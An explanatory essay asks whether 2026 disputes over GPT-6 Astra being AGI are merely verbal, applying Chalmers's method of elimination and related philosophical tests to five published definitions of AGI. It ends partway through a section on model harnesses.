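# Are disputes over whether AGI has arrived merely verbal?

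## What people are arguing about when they say AGI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is as intelligent as a person across the same wide range of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or translates. The field has not agreed on an exact version of that definition. OpenAI and several other companies have nevertheless made AGI their goal, and in 2026 some industry leaders began to say that they had reached it. Other people, looking at the same systems and test results, say that nobody has. Philosophers have long been wary of such arguments, because the two sides may agree about the facts and disagree only about what a word means.

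The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, helped to popularise it in the early 2000s, according to Kahn (2026) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* OpenAI and other companies took it up in the 2010s, at first as shorthand for a machine that would rival and then surpass human intelligence. The AI Now Institute argues in *The AGI Mythology* that it later became a centrepiece of their marketing.

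### The declarations of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary computer programs by itself and that set records on several tests of reasoning and science. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". But he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI.

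He was vaguer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that "we're into the AGI era now", and he thought OpenAI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" with the model before Astra, Astra itself or the one after. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said the company had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but that it had not happened that way.

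Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without qualification. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, congratulating OpenAI. He used the rest of the post to say that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, as The Next Web noted in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang's commercial interest in the claim is a reason to want evidence for it, but it doesn't suggest that the claim is false.

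Huang had already made a similar announcement in March, when Kahn reported him saying "We've achieved AGI", five months before anyone outside OpenAI could use Astra. At the end of August, the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, in *Jensen Huang szerint már itt van az AGI*, described him as finding the whole discussion of AGI pointless because he cared about AI doing useful work and making money. If AGI had been achieved in March, it could not have arrived in September unless the meaning of the word had changed in between.

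Neither man named a test that Astra had passed to qualify as AGI, and Huang gave no definition. Accounts differ on whether Brockman was using one. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, a research association, found no particular definition in either man's statement, but The Next Web took Brockman to be using OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. Even if he was, much remains unsettled, because OpenAI has published a second definition. Its charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could be smarter than most people on nearly any question put to it and still do little of the world's paid work, for example because it has no hands or loses track of a job after a week.

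OpenAI's leaders do not defend the term strongly. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called it very poorly defined and an irrelevant marketing term. When reporters asked Brockman whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer had any effect under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as a sign that the word had become an advertisement.

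### The objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, answered Huang within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question by corporate fiat. As a test, Marcus pointed to ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up at the end of 2024, ranging from following a new film and knowing when to laugh to making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

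Marcus viewed the model itself more favorably than Huang's post. In a tentative first reaction, which gleem and others quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote that Astra looked like a genuine advance. Nobody yet knew how robust its new abilities were, and he suspected that it would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), published in the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports objections from two Australian researchers. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, thinks Astra falls short of the standard he has in mind. He said he would be amazed if it had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of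 Sydney did not accept that Astra was AGI either, but she objected mainly to the question. Smarter than which humans, she asked, at what, and with the help of which tools? She said no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by.

Enthusiasts cited Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, did not claim that AGI had arrived. The test puts a system into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and the system must work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored almost perfectly with OpenAI's own memory features and a little under two thirds without them, and Brockman announced that the test was saturated, meaning that it could no longer tell better systems apart. ARC Prize was impressed too, but wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and recalled warning at the test's launch that saturation would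 not be proof. The games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike the world. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but it treats its test as a measure of only part of the remaining gap.

### The man, the tree and the squirrel

In *Pragmatism* (1907), the American philosopher William James describes a fierce argument among his friends on a camping trip. They had imagined a squirrel clinging to one side of a tree trunk and a man standing on the other side. The man walks round the tree to see the squirrel, but the squirrel moves round the trunk just as fast, so the tree is always between them. The friends were arguing about whether the man, who certainly goes round the tree, also goes round the squirrel.

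The party had split evenly, and each side wanted James to break the tie. He told them that whether the man goes round the squirrel depended on what they meant by "going round". If they meant passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, south, west and north again, he does. If they meant being first in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. Nobody was wrong about where the man walked or which way the squirrel faced, so once they had distinguished the two meanings, they had nothing left to find out.

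The argument over Astra looks much like this in places, and Forrester's verdict is the best example. In August 2025, Forrester defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. On that basis it declared that AGI is here. But it also acknowledges that Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends, and that models of its kind do not adapt to a person's preferences over months or build up the shared background that a colleague has. It places Astra at the lowest of four stages, which requires only effective work in a specific domain under close supervision. That fits poorly with a definition that requires autonomy across domains. Marcus or Walsh could agree with all of these observations and conclude that AGI is not here.

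Brockman's remark about "most people's AGI threshold" suggests the same thing. If people have different thresholds, one system can exceed some and fall short of others, so two people can seem to contradict each other when each is correct by their own threshold.

One or two of the more heated campers called James's distinction an evasion and said they meant just plain English "round". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a more respectable version of that complaint in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They hold that flexibility in the real world has historically been central to what AGI means, and that people who go by benchmark scores are confusing the two. They may well be right about the history, but that would show who is using the word properly, not how flexible Astra is. Their other claim, that high scores are a poor guide to flexibility, is about the systems,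 so deciding what the word means could not settle it.

### Verbal disputes, substantive disputes and cruxes

A *verbal dispute* arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. Suppose a Londoner says that the dentist is on the first floor and a New Yorker says the second. Both know that it is one flight up from the street, but British speakers start counting above the ground floor. In most conversations this dispute is *merely verbal*, meaning that nothing important depends on how anyone uses the word. If the New Yorker is directing an ambulance crew in London, the dispute is still verbal but not merely verbal, because the crew could go to the wrong floor.

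A *substantive dispute* is one that remains even when the parties agree on the meaning of every word in it. For example, two neighbours might disagree about whether a new bypass will reduce traffic on their street. They mean the same thing by "traffic" and could agree to measure it by counting cars on weekday mornings, but they would still expect different counts. Some substantive disputes are easy to settle, while others may never be settled.

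Many real arguments are *partly verbal*, meaning that they arise partly from different uses of a word and partly from a disagreement about the world. Suppose two friends disagree about whether a restaurant is cheap. One means cheap for that part of town, and the other means under £15 a head. They agree to use the £15 standard, but then find that one remembers paying £12 each and the other remembers £20. They can settle this by checking the menu, which they would probably not have thought to do while they were arguing about "cheap".

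In a similar exchange, Brockman's Stratechery interviewer said that AGI, for him, had to do with whether a model keeps learning, and asked whether writing notes to itself was enough. Brockman replied that it is a detail whether memory sits in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or in a scratchpad of notes. For him, the real question was whether the system can learn from a user and adapt. The issue is partly what "learning" should cover. But people could investigate how much a system can pick up from its own notes, and how long it can keep it, without using the word "AGI".

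The last term is *crux*. A claim is a person's crux if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. Suppose a couple are arguing about whether to buy a house. She is against it because she believes that the cellar floods, and she would agree to buy if a surveyor convinced her that it stays dry. Her crux is that the cellar floods. They also disagree about the kitchen tiles, but nothing they could learn about the tiles would change either person's mind about buying the house. Two people in the same argument can have different cruxes, and his may be about something else, such as the walk to the station.

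A prominent complaint is not always a crux. Marcus called robustness the key question about Astra's new abilities, but three of his ten tasks with Brundage require Pulitzer-worthy books, Oscar-worthy screenplays and Nobel-worthy discoveries. A system must manage eight of the ten to pass, so it has to manage at least one of those three. A system that did ordinary work with perfect reliability would therefore answer his worry about robustness and still fail his test. Similarly, Walsh's example of an eight-year-old may not be a crux for Brockman, who could admit that a child beats Astra at something trivial and still say that the AGI era has begun.

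Some of the September disagreement does seem to be about the world. Brockman described Astra's command of ordinary software as "almost this universal connector", which would let it do work that earlier systems could not, while Marcus expected it to stumble on open-ended tasks. They disagreed about what would happen when firms put the model to work. Not everyone close to OpenAI drew the same lesson from Astra as Huang, either. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved aligning and monitoring its models well enough to keep scaling them up at full speed for much longer. A reader can accept or reject that argument without deciding whether Astra is AGI.

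So the suspicion that James's story raises is at least partly right. To find out how much of the dispute is verbal, we can ask what people would still disagree about if they all adopted the same definition of AGI.

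## How to test whether a dispute is verbal

People can use a word competently for years without being able to define it, so getting two people to agree on a definition is often harder than it sounds. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that the parties instead stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about anything. But they can only interpret the result if they know what makes a dispute verbal, and Chalmers first rejected three plausible answers.

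### What makes a dispute verbal

On one common test, a dispute about a sentence is verbal if the parties define the sentence differently and agree about whether it is true on each definition. Chalmers accepts that such disputes are generally verbal, but he thinks many verbal disputes don't fit this description. In *Moby-Dick*, the narrator, Ishmael, insists that the whale is a fish, although he knows the naturalist Linnaeus had separated whales from fish. Ishmael doesn't dispute that whales have lungs and warm blood. He wants "fish" to cover animals that look and live like fish, while Linnaeus wants it to follow their anatomy. Neither man needs an exact definition of "fish" to have this argument, so there may be no definitions to compare.

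Another answer uses propositions, the claims that sentences express, instead of definitions. It counts a dispute as verbal if one party asserts a proposition *p*, the other denies a different proposition *q*, and both accept that *p* is true and *q* is false. Chalmers argues that this is still too narrow, using a variant of James's squirrel story. Suppose that both campers intend "go round" to mean whatever it means in English, and that English gives it only one relevant meaning. Then one camper asserts exactly what the other denies, and one of them is wrong. But they still agree about how the man and the squirrel moved, and a good dictionary would settle the argument. Chalmers doesn't insist on calling this a verbal dispute, because he thinks a disagreement about the label would itself be verbal.

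Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, quotes an everyday case from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American says that more than seven billion people live on Earth, and a German replies in English that there are far fewer. The German assumes that "billion" means the same as the German *Billion*, a million million. He intends to speak ordinary English, so his statement does contradict the American's, but the two do not disagree about how many people live on Earth.

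The philosopher Eli Hirsch, who regards many disputes in metaphysics as verbal, has a test that can handle this case. He asks us to imagine one community where everybody talks as the American does and another where everybody talks as the German does. If the two men would agree that each speaks the truth in his own community's language, their dispute is verbal. They would agree, because "billion" would mean a million million in the German's community.

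Chalmers's counterexample to Hirsch concerns the word "lie". Two people agree that Sue said something false but believed it, and they agree on how far she was to blame. One says she lied, because he assumes any false statement is a lie. He would change his mind if he thought about honest mistakes. A community of people like him would also change their minds on reflection, so "lie" would mean the same in their language as in ours, and his statement would be false in both. By Hirsch's test, the dispute is therefore not verbal, even though the two people agree about everything Sue said and believed.

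Chalmers's own definition covers all these cases. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly in virtue of a disagreement about what some expression in the disputed sentence means. "In virtue of" means more than "because of". If two colleagues fell out over a word and then contradicted each other about everything else out of spite, their later arguments would not be verbal. The meaning of a word is also more than the list of things it applies to. Jurors who disagree about whether the defendant killed anyone will disagree about whether to call him a murderer, even though they all know what "murderer" means.

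The definition works best if people have beliefs, at least tacit ones, about the meanings of the words they use. Cohnitz doubts that they always do, because psychologists have found that young children learn to use words before they can make judgments about language. Chalmers's rougher version avoids this difficulty by counting a dispute as verbal if reasonable parties would agree about the sentence once they came to agree about the word's meaning. He admits that this version has exceptions. He does not think he has an exact definition, and he relies partly on the peculiar pointlessness that verbal disputes share.

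### The method of elimination

Chalmers calls his test the method of elimination. Two people who suspect that their dispute turns on a particular word can apply it like this:

1. Ban the word, along with any other words that both parties accept as synonyms for it.
2. Look for a sentence, in the vocabulary that remains, about which the parties still disagree.
3. Check that the new disagreement is part of the original dispute. If the parties came to agree that the new sentence is true, they should also, if they are reasonable, agree that the original sentence is true. If they came to agree that the new sentence is false, they should agree that the original is false.
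4. If a word in the new sentence looks suspect too, ban it and repeat the process.

If the parties find a sentence that passes, their original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a related substantive dispute they can discuss instead. If they find none, the dispute was verbal, except in the rare case where the banned word expresses a concept so basic that no other words can state the issue.

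Step three stops people from changing the subject. Two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about whether NASA should send another probe there, but settling that would not change either person's mind about Pluto's status. The new sentence passes only if, for each of them, changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the original question.

Chalmers restricts that condition by excluding questions that would settle a dispute only by settling what a word means. Suppose both people believe that the president of an astronomical society decides what "planet" means. They know that one astronomer would include Pluto and another would not, but they disagree about which of the two is president. Finding out would settle their argument about Pluto, but only by settling what "planet" means, so the question passes step three but is excluded by the restriction.

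Even with the restriction, people will sometimes find a substantive question although their original dispute was wholly verbal. This can happen when the same information would change both parties' minds, even though they understand the original sentence differently. Chalmers is not much troubled by this, because the parties will at least have found something real to discuss.

### Applying the method to free will

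Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists believe people could have free will even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this. Philosophers have often suspected that the two sides simply mean different things by "free will".

With "free will" banned, a compatibilist and an incompatibilist might still disagree about the sentence "People can be morally responsible for their actions even if determinism is true." If either of them changed their mind about it, they would also change their mind about whether free will is compatible with determinism. The sentence therefore passes the test, and their dispute looks at least partly substantive.

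But they may not mean the same thing by "morally responsible", so they should ban that phrase too. Suppose he means that it makes sense to blame people and expect better of them, while she means that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, whether or not punishing them does any good. They may then agree that determinism allows for responsibility in his sense but not in hers. In that case, they disagree only about whether "free will" should require the stronger kind of responsibility, and their dispute was verbal after all.

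The result depends on who is arguing. Chalmers suggests that the disagreement about free will between the British philosopher Peter Strawson and his son Galen may be substantive, because they disagree about moral responsibility itself. The disagreement between J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may be verbal, because they seem to agree about responsibility and differ over what "free will" requires. For other pairs, the underlying question is whether anyone could have acted differently. All of these pairs can argue about the sentence "Free will is compatible with determinism", so nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether a dispute about it is verbal.

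In James's example, two people might disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel because one of them thinks the animal is a mouse. Their dispute would be substantive, even though it is about the same sentence. A verdict on one pair of disputants therefore does not necessarily apply to everyone who takes the same sides, and a public debate may include both verbal and substantive disputes.

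Chalmers calls one version of the method the subscript gambit. It is for questions of the form "What is X?", which he thinks are particularly likely to lead to verbal disputes. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They stop using the word "freedom" and call the two abilities freedom₁ and freedom₂. They can then discuss both abilities without having to agree on which one "freedom" refers to.

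They might still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, or whether freedom₁ is what people truly value, which gives them a clearer question to argue about. But if they agree that freedom₁ is enough for a watered-down kind of responsibility, and that freedom₂ would be more valuable if anyone had it, they disagree only about the label. The subscript gambit is quick when each side has a definition. When neither side has one, as with Ishmael and Linnaeus, they have to use the general method.

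### Rival accounts and related techniques

Philosophers still disagree about what counts as a verbal dispute. In *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, Becker argues that talking past each other and not really disagreeing are different things, and that both deserve the name. This may be why some of Chalmers's rivals focus on what people are trying to say and others on what they believe.

By C. S. I. Jenkins's definition, quoted in Miller (2022), *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, two people have a merely verbal dispute when they are sincerely engaged in what looks like a dispute, they do not disagree about its subject matter, and they only appear to disagree because they use some part of language differently. The sincerity requirement rules out actors and people playing devil's advocate. Chalmers's rougher test does not, because someone who only pretends to object already agrees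 with the other person and would still agree if they settled what every word meant. It is therefore worth checking that both people believe what they are saying before banning any words.

Miller complains that Jenkins gives no way to identify the subject matter of a dispute. In his example, Aidan says in a Dublin pub that Bernie Sanders won "the election" with 79.6% of the vote. Evan, who has been in a separate conversation at the same table, says it was 69.8%. Both figures are right, because Aidan means the Alaskan primary and Evan the Hawaiian one. They use the word "election" in the same general sense but are discussing different elections. Miller's remedy is to identify what both people already accept, their common ground, and see whether each person's claim is part of it. Aidan and Evan know both results, so if they listed them they would see that they agreed. This works well when two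 people are equally well informed, but is less useful when neither knows what facts the other has.

Balcerak Jackson holds that a dispute is verbal if there is no question that both parties are trying to answer. In his example, a stranger asks two people where to buy books on metaphysics. Both use "metaphysics" to mean a branch of philosophy, and both know that the downtown bookshop stocks books on past lives but none on philosophy. One assumes that the stranger is interested in past lives and sends her there. The other assumes that she wants philosophy and says that the shop has no books on metaphysics.

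Sassarini (2025), in *Frege Puzzles in Metaphysical Debates*, sees no need for a new account here. The two people disagree about what the stranger meant by "metaphysics" on that occasion, so the dispute could be verbal by Chalmers's definition too. She seems to be right. But asking each person which question they are answering is still a quick check, especially when someone else, such as a reporter or judge, asked the question. The check doesn't show whether those questions matter, since people talking past each other may both be discussing something important.

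Cohnitz is more worried about disputes that people cannot resolve by choosing their words better. In an example he takes from an earlier paper by Chalmers, a human and a Martian look at a table with two apples. The human counts two objects. The Martian counts three, because Martians treat the pair as a further object. They could try subscripts and agree that there are two human-objects and three Martian-objects. But the human might insist that the third object does not really exist, and the Martian that it does. If their concepts of existence differ, and neither can acquire the other's, they will never find the words to clear up the confusion.

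This dispute would seem substantive by Chalmers's method. Cohnitz thinks the two parties are still talking past each other, and calls their problem a deep conceptual disagreement. In a shallow disagreement, both parties have the concepts they need to draw the distinction, and drawing it ends the dispute. He concedes that tests like Chalmers's cannot identify the deep cases, and that identifying them would take independent evidence. Still, his example is a reason not to conclude that a dispute is substantive merely because it survives a change of vocabulary.

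Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, recommended banning disputed words in 2008, three years before Chalmers's paper appeared. He called it "tabooing" a word, after the party game in which players have to describe a word without saying it. His example was the question of whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Without the word "sound", one person says the tree makes the air vibrate, the other says nobody hears anything, and they find that they agree.

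Yudkowsky's rule is stricter than Chalmers's, because he also warned against replacing the banned word with another convenient label. People should instead describe what someone could observe and the mechanism behind it. This helps prevent vague substitutes. Someone who can't call a student "intelligent" might otherwise say that she "really gets it", when it would be more informative to say which problems she can solve and with how much help. Chalmers would reach the same point by banning "really gets it" in the next round. The stricter rule is less suitable for moral questions, because two people can agree about every observable consequence of an action and still disagree about whether it was right. Someone thinking alone can also ban a word to check whether a favourite claim has any content without it.

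*Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes a technique taught by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree look for a second statement that they also disagree about and that is crucial to both their beliefs. Any sentence that passes step three of Chalmers's method will be a double crux, but not every double crux will pass that step, so finding one is not enough to show that a dispute is substantive. For example, the question of who is president of the astronomical society would be a double crux for the two people arguing about Pluto, although their dispute is verbal.

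Double crux is more useful once the parties have removed the verbal part of their dispute and want to know what evidence would change their minds. Banning the term "free will" may lead two philosophers to a question about moral responsibility without showing them how to answer it. CFAR described the core concept of double crux as fairly settled but said that people were still experimenting with how to carry it out. Sabien labels the material "preliminary/tentative" in *Double Crux*, a later version for CFAR's handbook.

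A test from Kocurek's *Modeling Metadisputes* is more helpful for showing whether a dispute is only partly verbal, which none of these techniques is designed to do. Each party tries out the other's interpretation of the disputed sentence. The dispute is wholly verbal if the disagreement disappears whichever interpretation they share, wholly factual if it survives on every interpretation, and partly verbal if it survives on some but not others. The friends arguing about the cheap restaurant still disagreed under the £15 standard, but they might have agreed that it was cheap for that part of town, which would make their dispute partly verbal.

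The test has limits because it may be unclear how to interpret what someone believes. In another paper, Kocurek argues that no test works for every dispute, and that there may be no fact of the matter about whether some disputes are verbal.

### Disagreeing about what something really is

People who have been through this process may feel that it left out the question they cared about. They may say that they agree about everything freedom₁ and freedom₂ involve but still disagree about which of them is freedom.

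Chalmers replies that it is hard to see what this disagreement amounts to. If it is about how a community uses the word "freedom", linguists can investigate it, and if it is about the concept people ordinarily think with, psychologists can. Otherwise, he doubts that anything important depends on the answer. If someone offered a prize for proving that the man goes round the squirrel, the answer would be worth money, but the judges could award the prize by settling what "go round" means. He contrasts this with a dispute about the exact position of a particle. That dispute is normally pointless too, but if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on the particle, nobody could work out the particle's position by studying language.

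Sassarini sides with the objectors. She argues that people who agree about a whale's lungs and blood may disagree about what it is to be a fish, rather than about the word "fish". Two people could have that disagreement without knowing any English. She also points out that scientists may have good reasons to prefer one answer. Polar bears may have diverged from ancestral brown bears about 500,000 years ago, and the two now differ in appearance, behaviour and genes, but they can still interbreed and have fertile young. Whether they belong to one species depends on whether ancestry or interbreeding matters more for classification. Biologists can't settle that by consulting a dictionary, but one criterion may give them an objectively better theory.

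Sassarini is right that this is a real question, but biologists can ask it without using the word "species", by asking which way of grouping the bears explains more about how they live and how they evolved. If they disagree about that, their dispute was not wholly verbal by Chalmers's method either. He advises us to stop asking what X is, decide what we want the concept to do, and find out what can do it.

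The two philosophers disagree more clearly about cases where people agree on how well each candidate does every job but still argue about which one is really X. Sassarini accepts that there may sometimes be no objective answer, for example about whether a bachelor has to be eligible for marriage, but she thinks people can still disagree, as they do about the best Italian dish. Perhaps they can, but it is unclear how they could find out who was right. It is therefore fair for Chalmers to challenge people who say that something "isn't really X" to explain, without using the word, what difference it makes.

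## Separating the definitions of AGI and applying each to the same system

Chalmers's subscript gambit suits AGI well because several groups have published definitions of the term. The five main definitions can be labelled AGI(work), AGI(profile), AGI(learning), AGI(breadth) and AGI(tasks), since names are easier to remember than numbered subscripts.

### The five definitions

AGI(work) is the definition in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must need little supervision and do better than people, not just equal them. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, although many people now use "AGI" as if it did. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains why in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Robots kept struggling to handle objects, so common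 definitions moved away from physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later anything a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. An AI that outperformed every office worker but couldn't do physical work, such as mending a roof, might satisfy someone who reads "work" in this narrower way.

AGI(profile) compares a system with people one mental ability at a time. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from a theory that psychologists built from a century of intelligence tests. The list covers general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability is worth 10%, and only a system that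 scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets exceptional strength in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth would score 90%, which seems close to AGI even if the system could not remember anything from the day before. This is a good reason not to use the score to measure how close a system is to AGI, but it doesn't affect the pass mark, because a system can reach 100% only with full marks in every area.

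*Position* (2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It grades general systems from "emerging" to "superhuman" and places ChatGPT in the "emerging" grade, which covers systems that equal or slightly surpass an unskilled person. But as Scientific American pointed out, the paper doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many a system must manage, or how to measure the people it is compared with.

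Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) fill in some of that detail for the same company in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They propose testing ten faculties and comparing each result with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They set no pass mark, but they hold that a system that lags behind people in any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Their list includes social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), neither of which is among Hendrycks and colleagues' ten areas, so even two people who favour AGI(profile) could reach different verdicts on the same system.

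AGI(learning) depends on how efficiently a system picks up new skills, not on what it already knows. François Chollet, the researcher who devised the ARC tests, defines intelligence as this efficiency, and ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". By this standard, a program that needed a million practice games to become a chess champion might be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after ten.

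AGI(breadth) is the easiest definition to satisfy. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the leading chatbots were already AGI. Earlier programs did one job, such as playing chess or diagnosing infections, but these chatbots could handle almost any topic, dozens of languages and tasks that their designers had never thought of. The definition requires competence at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, as long as the task can be posed and answered in ordinary language and the result can be measured. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that chatbots invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. They compared the chatbots to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable by later standards. They also preferred a scorecard to a single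 yes or no, so treating their view as a threshold simplifies it.

AGI(tasks) is the list that Marcus and Brundage drew up for a bet about the end of 2027. In Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the tasks are:

1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes;
2. do the same for a new novel;
3. write engaging obituaries without making anything up;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it;
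5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not an expert;
7. write Pulitzer-calibre books;
8. write Oscar-calibre screenplays;
9. make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries;
10. translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A system must complete eight of the ten tasks, and a panel of judges decides whether it has. The rules forbid using ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task, using perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

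### Five verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society compared the model's results with a long list of proposed tests for AGI and noted that no test is generally accepted. The scores it collected match those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and in ARC Prize's analysis. ARC Prize tested Astra with two *harnesses* (software that gives a model memory, tools and instructions).

| Definition | Condition | Best public evidence on Astra | Verdict |
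|---|---|---|---|
| AGI(work) | Works autonomously and outperforms people at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use | Untested |
| AGI(profile) | Matches educated adults in every ability on a list | Only an older model's score: 57% for GPT-5, with zero for storing memories | Untested |
| AGI(learning) | Learns any skill a person can, as efficiently | ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% with the standard harness, 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning | Not met with the standard harness |
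| AGI(breadth) | Competent at almost any measurable information task | High scores in mathematics, science and web browsing; mixed ones in office work | Met, on its proponents' reading |
| AGI(tasks) | Succeeds at eight of the ten tasks | No ruling from the judges | Untested |

AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam cover some of the work that AGI(work) is about, but OpenAI listed no human scores beside Astra's. Astra's score of 41.4% doesn't look like outperforming people, although it is more than double the 18.1% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has a more relevant test, GDPval, which compares a model's work with that of professionals from dozens of occupations, but it published no GDPval score for Astra, as EconoTimes noted in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

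One weakness could settle whether Astra meets AGI(profile) without a full set of tests. If Astra still scores zero for storing long-term memories, it cannot get more than 90%. Forrester's observation that it loses what it learns when a session ends suggests that it would do badly on memory storage. But OpenAI has given Astra a way to keep notes and search its earlier work during long coding jobs, and whether that counts as memory is a separate question. DeepMind's profile is harder to complete because Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

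On AGI(learning), Astra did better than ARC Prize, which set the test, had expected. ARC Prize had predicted that AI would need far more exploration than people to solve an unfamiliar game. It measured efficiency by counting actions, and its baseline was the median among members of the public who completed each level. With the harness that preserves its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It was much less efficient with money. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, so the cost of Astra's best run, nearly $19,000, would have paid for more than 1,400 human attempts. The test also covers only games, which are a small part of "any skill a human can" acquire.

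The verdict for AGI(tasks) is "untested" rather than "not met" because nobody has tried Astra on most of the ten tasks under the agreed rules. In the launch-day post that gleem quoted, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are at least relevant to the fourth task, learning new video games. For the tenth task, Marcus and Brundage suggested that a system should translate the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into checkable form and get all 20 right. OpenAI has used Astra to do this for one very difficult proof, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it could do 20.

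Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, found a similar pattern in older evidence. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks and colleagues' scores and Chollet's learning efficiency did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so this is a demonstration rather than an independent test.

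The 2023 version of GPT-4 was already AGI under AGI(breadth) but scored 27% under AGI(profile). Someone could accept both results without changing their mind about what GPT-4 can do.

One person can also hold two of these definitions. Marcus co-wrote both *A Definition of AGI* and the bet. Forrester accuses him of helping to develop that definition and then shifting the debate to the ten tasks, some of which look more like superintelligence. Forrester is right that the standards differ, since hardly any well-educated adults could write a Pulitzer-calibre book. But the bet dates from December 2024 and the definition from October 2025, so Marcus did not invent a harder test after seeing Astra. It would still help if he said which standard he would accept as sufficient.

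### What counts as the system

A model needs a program, called a harness, to play a game. The harness sends it the screen, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers, so every score measures the model and harness together.

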